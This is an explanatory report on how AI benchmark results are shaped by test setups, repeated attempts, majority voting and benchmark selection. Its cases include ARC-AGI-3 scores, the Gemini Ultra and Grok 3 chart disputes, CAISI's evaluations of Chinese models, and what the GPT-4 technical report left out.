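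Reasoning effort affected scores much more in the standard setup, where they ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, than in the adapted setup, where they ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. Astra's standard score was higher with no reasoning (35.2 percent) than with low effort (17.5 percent), perhaps because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes it keeps.

OpenAI had asked testers to use these settings before Astra existed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official setup discarded the reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that its models are trained to retain their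 reasoning and do so in its products.

That result was self-reported by a company explaining away a bad score, but ARC Prize's own runs in September supported the main point that the standard setup held OpenAI's models back. The gap between the two setups was later even larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### Which score people heard about

OpenAI put the 99.9 percent score in the opening paragraphs of its GPT-6 Astra announcement. ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. A harness is the software around a model and is part of the test setup. The headline goes too far. The two settings let Astra use its abilities, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, had reached only 38.3 percent with them, though on a different set of games.

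Comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the official leaderboard would be just as misleading, because both the model and the setup differ. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

The press did much of the publicising of GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 percent score on ARC-AGI-3. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's launch graphs, and ARC-AGI-3 is not among them. But TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gave the 100 percent score in its headline and did not mention the 70.3 percent score from the other test setup.

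### How extra attempts and votes raise a score

A developer can also raise a score by giving the model several attempts at each question. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

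How much repeated attempts raise a benchmark score depends on how the model's successes are spread across problems. If the model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, ten attempts raise its score from 10 to about 65 percent. If it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its score stays at 10 percent no matter how many attempts it gets.

Pass@k describes a useful ability when someone can recognise the right answer. A hacker who needs one working attack can try ten and see which one succeeds, but a patient who gets ten different diagnoses from a chatbot isn't helped by the correct one if they can't tell which it is.

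A stricter rule counts a question only if the model gets it right every time. For its November launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions on a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model's single-attempt score must therefore lie between 62.5 and 91 percent. It would be 62.5 percent if the model always got some questions right and always failed the others, and 91 percent if every question were equally hard, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62.

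Majority voting doesn't need anyone to recognise the right answer. The tester samples *k* answers to the same question, $a_1$ to $a_k$, and submits the one that appears most often:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if sample *i* gave the answer *a*, and 0 otherwise. With 64 samples, benchmark charts often label the result "cons@64", short for consensus.

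The right answer can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time. Out of 64 votes, the right answer gets about 26 on average and each wrong answer gets about six. A wrong answer ties or wins on only about one question in 1,000, so voting raises the score from 40 percent to almost 100.

Voting can also lower a model's accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time but gives the same wrong answer 45 percent of the time, the right answer wins only about a third of 64-sample votes, and its chance of winning falls towards zero as the number of samples grows. Voting therefore helps most on questions where a model makes many different mistakes, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers, and does little when it consistently makes the same one.

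### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, next to 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google had sampled 32 answers to each question, with the model reasoning step by step, and used a form of voting to choose among them. GPT-4's score came from one answer per question, after a prompt containing five example questions.

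Google's technical report for Gemini also gave results for both models with the same methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One answer, after five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer, with step-by-step reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority vote over 32 answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Google's method with 32 answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead with every method except the one Google had designed. That method used the majority answer if enough of the 32 samples agreed, and otherwise used the model's single most likely answer. Google chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using practice questions. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain Gemini's five-point gain over ordinary voting.

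Google justified this method in its report by saying that Gemini Ultra reached its highest accuracy with it. That supports a claim about what Gemini could do, but not a comparison of its 90.0 with GPT-4's 86.4. The comparison gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points. Using the same method for both models would have reduced the lead to 2.7, and the usual five-example test would have put Gemini 2.7 behind. Within a week Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, responded with its own prompting method, which brought GPT-4 to 90.1 percent, and by then the scores reflected how much effort each side had put into prompting.

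### Grok 3

xAI had a similar dispute with OpenAI in February 2025. When xAI launched Grok 3, it published a chart of scores on AIME 2025, a math competition for American high-school students. Grok 3's scores included majority voting over 64 samples, while the score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort did not. With voting, Grok 3 scored 93.3 percent, or 28 of the 30 problems.

OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini's score with voting. When the models got only one attempt per problem, both versions of Grok 3 scored below o3-mini at high effort, so the order in the chart depended on voting.

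Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. OpenAI had reported voted scores when it announced its o1 model in 2024. It said o1 solved 74 percent of that year's AIME problems with one sample and 83 percent with a vote over 64 samples. But OpenAI used those charts to compare its own models, and it also gave o1's score without voting. Babuschkin's reply also isn't evidence that Grok 3 was the better model.

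Voting raised o1's score by nine points but still left 17 percent of the problems unsolved, so o1 must often have repeated the same wrong answer on those problems. A reader can't calculate a fair voting score for o3-mini from its single-attempt score without knowing how its errors were spread.

### The same problem in OpenAI's latest comparisons

OpenAI's own launch in November 2026 raised similar questions. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost. IBTimes UK noted that Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had run. Those nine tasks are 7 percent of the test, so including them could move Fable's score by several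 points.

The choice of effort setting probably exaggerated the cost difference. Mowshowitz found that Fable at xhigh tied with Astra at 62 points on the Artificial Analysis index, and that the maximum setting raised Fable's score only to 65. A customer who cared about cost would be unlikely to use the maximum setting for every task.

OpenAI also compared the two models on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing. HK01's *OpenAI推GPT-6.2 Astra及Sol 效能升成本降 更首達自我改進門檻* reports that OpenAI took Fable's score from Artificial Analysis, which had run Fable in a simple open program called mini-swe-agent. Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable in its own program, Claude Code, at the highest effort. Using an outside tester's score for a rival is better than running the rival's model yourself, but it can still mean comparing a model in a plain setup with one in a setup built for it.

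### Which score is the capability

The leading models rank differently under the two ARC-AGI-3 setups. The scores below for the three latest models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
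| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Anthropic led by 11 points in the standard setup, but a reader who saw only the 100 percent score would think OpenAI led. Google was 20 points behind OpenAI in one setup and less than three points behind in the other.

The argument for testing a model in the best achievable setup is that people will use it that way. A government assessing whether a model could break into its networks has to assume that the attacker will turn on every helpful setting. If it had relied on the standard setup in July, it would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play a simple game. The adapted setup was also cheaper, and OpenAI sells those settings to any customer.

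But a developer can keep improving a setup until the setup itself solves part of the task. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a program that let it write and run code, and the model built its own maze solvers and planning tools. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help. A sensible rule would allow general-purpose settings that any customer can use, such as OpenAI's memory settings, and exclude setups built for one benchmark, such as a program written to play these particular games.

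ARC Prize keeps a standard setup so that readers can compare models without wondering which company worked harder on its software. It also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the standard setup favours models that write good notes for themselves over those trained to rely on hidden reasoning. The Decoder also described a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it had, some of Anthropic's lead may have come from the interface.

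The 100 percent score is better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in these games, because an outsider measured it using settings that customers can buy. But it is a poor guide to which model is ahead. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the adapted setup no longer separates the best models, and it shows almost no progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, although the standard score rose by nearly eight points. A fairer comparison would let every developer use its own general-purpose settings within the same budget, on games hard enough that no model scores 100 percent.

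ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels the setup on its leaderboard. To interpret either score, a reader needs to know the effort setting, the cost, the tools, what the model could remember between steps and which set of games the tester used. For other benchmarks, the reader also needs to know how many attempts the model had and whether the score counts the first answer, any correct answer or the most common answer. Developers often omit these details.

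The reader also needs to know which version of the model the tester had. TecStudio reported that an OpenAI employee partly blamed changes made in the last days before launch for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's early reviews and the public's complaints. Some reviewers had tried the model before those changes, and there were no new tests between then and launch.

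## DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2: Chinese developers' claims tested by a US agency

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own data as showing a gap of only two months. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so CAISI could run it independently, and it got almost exactly the same score as DeepSeek on a benchmark both had used. The two estimates differed mainly because each side chose different benchmarks.

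### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the model beat the American models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded that V4 Pro trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*, The Next Web called this self-assessment candid and unusual for a model release.

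The estimate covered only reasoning. On agentic tasks, DeepSeek ranked V4 Pro level with the best open-weight models and slightly below the closed ones. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the model came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

The scores make V4 Pro look better than DeepSeek's summary of them does. The report gives results for both V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro led on eight and trailed by a point or less on four others. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were each about two months old, so CAISI had good reason to say that DeepSeek's data put the model two months behind. But DeepSeek never stated that figure. CAISI's estimate exceeds the lag DeepSeek did state by two to five months, not six.

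### Where the results differed

CAISI published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* on 1 May. It ran the model on rented processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including maximum reasoning effort. It first repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it had installed the model correctly. DeepSeek had reported 90.1 percent, and CAISI got 90.

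CAISI then compared the model with American ones on nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
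| PortBench (software, non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

In science and mathematics, DeepSeek scored about the same as Opus 4.6. On the last three tests in the table, it scored 14 to 17 points below Opus 4.6 and 33 to 39 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as DeepSeek V4. PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

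Selective reporting explains only part of this. DeepSeek could not have reported a PortBench score, because CAISI keeps the tasks private. It could have run the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles or a hacking benchmark, but its results table includes neither, so it leaves out whole skills. The table also lacks four of the science and mathematics tests that CAISI used, but V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all four. DeepSeek therefore doesn't seem to have picked unusually favourable tests within the skills it did cover.

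CAISI also presented its results selectively. It set a chart of DeepSeek's benchmarks beside a second chart of tests "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". The eight-month estimate uses the whole suite, but a reader who looked only at the charts would think less of the model than one who read the table.

Contamination could have raised the scores on older public tests, but CTF-Archive is public too, and DeepSeek did badly on it. Buying training data for specific benchmarks may matter more. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many AI companies do this for benchmarks on which they trail, and their published scores are still real. Such companies will score well on popular tests and less well on tests that nobody trains for. American companies also buy this data, so the practice can explain a Chinese lag only if Chinese companies rely on it more.

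The test setup accounts for some of the gap in software. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6 percent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6. CAISI measured 74 and 79, which is almost seven points lower for V4 Pro and about two points lower for Opus 4.6. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to get lower scores on this benchmark than other testers, probably because of its prompt, agent program and token budget.

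### How nine scores become one number

CAISI combines its results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability $\theta_i$, task *j* has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

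A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties from the recorded results, much as Arena estimates ratings from votes, so it can compare models that were given partly different tests.

CAISI then converts the abilities into points on the same scale as Arena's ratings, so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). GPT-5.5 received 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. This 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek's odds on any task ($10^{460/400}$). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and DeepSeek's are 1 to 14, a success rate of about 7 percent. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 90 percent of the time, DeepSeek would succeed about 39 percent of the time. Each rating has a 95 percent confidence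 interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds is probably between 11 and 18.

A 14-fold difference in the odds of solving each task produces a smaller ratio between overall benchmark scores, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If GPT-5.5 solved half the tasks in a benchmark 95 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time, DeepSeek would solve the first half about 57 percent of the time and the second half about 7 percent. The overall scores would be 72.5 and 32 percent, close to what CAISI measured on the hacking challenges.

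The combined rating also depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Hacking and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did badly, had only one of the nine benchmarks each, so those two tests counted as much as the five in software and mathematics combined. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the full score from them.

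To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. This match is harder to follow than the rest of the evaluation because GPT-5 is not in the results table. CAISI's *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, does include GPT-5 in its table, and the two tables have four benchmarks in common.

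| Benchmark | GPT-5, tested in 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model was ahead on all four benchmarks. CAISI may have changed its test setup in between, or GPT-5 may have done much better on the other benchmarks. In either case, the eight-month figure depends heavily on tests outside this table, and outsiders would need the results for individual tasks to recalculate it.

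These statistical methods are also less established for AI models than for students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. Standard tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could rank models unreliably when there were few of them or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI had 35 models, where an exam board would have thousands of students, but it used the simplest version of the method, which has fewer quantities to estimate. Such errors are unlikely to erase a 460-point lead, but they could easily change an estimate of eight months to six or seven.

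### GLM-5.2

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The company put the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

Z.ai's claim covered only coding, so CAISI's software tests are a fairer check of it than CAISI's overall rating. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 75 and 87 percent. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but these results contradict Z.ai's comparison with Anthropic's models. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored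 half a point higher than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's PortBench results were also unflattering. Opus 4.8 hardly improved on the 60 percent that Opus 4.6 had scored in May, although CAISI's SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 79 percent for Opus 4.6 to 87 percent for Opus 4.8.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI again began by reproducing Z.ai's results, on GPQA Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition. For mathematics questions, it used Z.ai's published prompt, which requires an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Without the prompt, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. That would have moved it from level with the best American models to about the level of GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model. A careless or hostile tester could have left out the prompt and published the lower scores without fabricating anything.

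Z.ai reported no hacking results for GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, the model solved 39 percent of the CTF-Archive challenges, compared with 48 percent for Opus 4.8 and 71 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Hacking had been one of DeepSeek V4's weakest fields, but GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models in hacking than it was overall. A missing result in a developer's report therefore doesn't always mean that the model is weak in that field.

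Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. The firm gave no comparable figure for American companies, and its count goes back to 2021.

Z.ai reported more about its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. It published its own cybersecurity tests and delayed releasing the weights because of the risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also published an unfavorable comparison, in which GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, and Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7 percent, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*.

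### The same pattern before and after

CAISI found a similar split in 2025, using older benchmarks. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes these results.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
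| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The two Chinese models nearly matched GPT-5 on general knowledge but trailed it by more than 33 points on Cybench, a hacking benchmark whose tasks are public. Their weakness in hacking was therefore already visible without a secret test.

Moonshot AI announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks the company reported. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking or demanding mathematics. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

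Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3's hacking ability within a week of the announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Decoder reported scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any.

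The institutes also had Kimi K3 carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network on its own. Kimi K3's overall hacking rating is less certain than other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

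CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench earlier that month, three points lower than in the joint test. The same agency's scores for the same model can therefore vary between tests, though this difference is much smaller than the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the leaders.

### Why the lag ranges from six weeks to eight months

The lag usually means the time since the leaders reached the Chinese model's current level. Because companies release models in jumps, the result depends on whether the analyst uses the American model just above that level, the one just below it, or a trend line through all of them. scaling01 did all three for Kimi K3 on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, the lag was about a month and a half against the neighbouring models and 2.9 months by trend line. On Epoch AI's scale, using a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated, it was 4.4 to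 5.3 months against the neighbouring models and 6.1 months by trend line.

Lag can also be measured forward, as the time until the Chinese model's successors reach the leaders' present level. scaling01 projects from trend lines that Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its release. This forecast is much less certain, but it is closer to what a government needs to know when deciding how long it could safely slow down.

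The two kinds of lag differ when the leaders have just made a large advance. The average four-month lag that Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models in 2026 corresponds to 8 points on its scale. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. The gap is therefore four months when measured by how long ago closed models were at the same level, but it represents roughly seven or eight months of progress.

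CAISI and Artificial Analysis also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out in May that CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, while Artificial Analysis's index shows it holding fairly steady. Their different scales could explain some of this disagreement. Artificial Analysis's index stops at 100, while CAISI's rating has no upper limit. On a single task, improving the odds of success tenfold raises a model's success rate from 50 to 91 percent, but a second tenfold improvement raises it only to 99. An index of percentages therefore shrinks the leaders' later gains, while CAISI's rating counts both improvements equally.

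Artificial Analysis and CAISI also measure different things. scaling01 calculated that agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness. A business choosing a model may reasonably prefer it to CAISI's mix of puzzles, hacking and competition mathematics.

The steady gap on Artificial Analysis's index did not last. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Opus 4.8 scored 56, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. By late November, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader, partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its method.

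The estimates for individual models are below. CAISI named the American models comparable to GLM-5.2, and the gap in months is the difference between release dates. Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3, reported by Tom's Hardware, compares that model with Claude Opus 5.5. UK AISI's figures come from separate hacking tests.

| Model | Who estimated it | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---:|
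| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Reasoning | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, from Artificial Analysis | Mostly agentic work and coding | About 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, with Epoch AI's method | Overall | 4.4–5.3 |
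| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Overall | 6–7 |

CAISI's figure of eight months is the highest, but only a month above the long-run average of seven that Epoch AI calculated with a different suite. The lowest figure comes from the index that gives the most weight to tasks companies can easily train for.

### A rival government as the tester

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the results. The department sets the rules that limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the Kimi K3 test as proof that the United States still leads. The Decoder suspected that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also covered matters unrelated to capability. It measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English) and noted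 that few people had downloaded it.

Chinese readers have been told to expect bias in American assessments of Chinese models. In September the Chinese outlet Huxiu republished a translated report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank that wants the Commerce Department to assess major Chinese models within 72 hours of their release. The Chinese editors' introduction to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) described the security threats in the report as arguments for lobbying the American state to suppress China.

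An agency that wanted to please Congress could have overstated or understated how far Chinese models lag. A long lag supports the claim that export controls are working, while a short one supports calls for tougher controls. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also used the near-frontier performance of Chinese models to argue that the United States must build its own open-weight alternative.

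CAISI's conduct is some evidence of good faith. It used Z.ai's favourable prompt, reproduced the developers' scores and published results in which Chinese models won. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks.

UK AISI's separate hacking tests are better evidence because they use different tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, as CAISI had found, and matched the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. But Britain is an American ally, and its tests covered only hacking. They also suggest that the gap with the frontier narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while CAISI's chart of overall capability shows it widening.

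PortBench is harder to defend because nobody outside CAISI can check whether its tasks are fair or its grading is correct. The usual argument for secrecy is that developers train on any test they can see. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the agency, made this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Scale AI has a financial interest in the argument because it sells such tests, but the history of SWE-bench Verified supports it.

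CAISI also kept the test questions more secret when testing the Chinese models, which it ran on its own servers, than when testing the American ones, which it reached through outside cloud services. There is no evidence that any American company has trained on the questions.

Someone who distrusts the US agency can set aside PortBench and still check much of the rest of its evaluation, because the CTF-Archive challenges and DeepSeek V4's weights are public. With enough processors, anyone could rerun the hacking test on which DeepSeek did worst, using a better agent program or a larger budget.

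Budgets are a reasonable complaint. CAISI stopped each SWE-bench Verified attempt after 500,000 weighted tokens, counting every token the model wrote in full, every new token it read at 23 percent and all input, including text it read again, at 2 percent. Suppose each step produces 300 tokens and brings in 700 new ones, and the model rereads the whole record before every step. After *n* steps it has used about

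$$300n + 0.23 \times 700n + 0.02 \times \frac{1000n^2}{2} = 461n + 10n^2$$

weighted tokens. It would reach CAISI's limit after about 200 steps, while DeepSeek's own tests allowed 500. If some repairs need more than 200 steps, CAISI's score will be lower even though neither side made a mistake.

All the models faced the same limit, so the limit biases the comparison only if the Chinese models need more steps. UK AISI checked this for its short hacking tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt and using a larger set of tasks. Each Chinese model still matched the same American models. But UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it did not tune its setup for them.

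Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out price. UK AISI estimated that one full attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore try about 70 times with DeepSeek's model. Repeated attempts would help with tasks the model occasionally completes, though not with tasks it can never do.

CAISI responds to the charge of selective testing by saying that it committed to its whole suite before seeing the results. That prevents it from dropping a test because DeepSeek did well. But CAISI had known since 2025 that Chinese models were weak at hacking when it gave that field a fifth of the weight, and outsiders have no independent evidence of when it fixed the list of tests.

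CAISI's benchmark suite also changed within ten weeks. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 has no ARC-AGI-2 score and adds ExploitBench. DeepSeek V4 had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, so the test's absence may explain some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six. CAISI could remove this doubt by publishing its list of benchmarks and their weights before the next Chinese release, and by recalculating older models' ratings whenever the list changes.

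## Technical reports: what they disclose and what they leave out

CAISI published the token budget behind its DeepSeek scores, so outsiders can work out how the budget might have lowered those scores. Developers' own technical reports often omit such details about their tests. Many also leave out the training data, which outsiders need to check for contamination, or the computing power used, which a rival needs to judge whether it could build a similar model.

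### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with the model that March, describes what GPT-4 can do but gives no details of its size, architecture (the design of its network), hardware, training compute, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason and that safety would matter more as models became more capable.

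The GPT-4 Technical Report includes a graph of performance on part of a coding test against training compute. It shows that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. But the graph gives compute only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much was actually used.

OpenAI was more open about the benchmark scores. If GPT-4 had seen some of an exam's questions in training, OpenAI scored the model with and without those questions and reported the lower result. It dropped the BIG-bench benchmark after finding that parts of it had got into the training data by mistake. It also disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on some of the practice questions for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. It stated how many example questions each model had received before a test, such as 25 for GPT-4 and eight for Google's PaLM on one science benchmark.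 But nobody outside OpenAI could repeat its checks for leaked test questions without the training data.

### The bar exam percentile

The most widely publicised result was GPT-4's score on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400 and put it at about the 90th percentile of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, estimated that the same score was below the 69th percentile.

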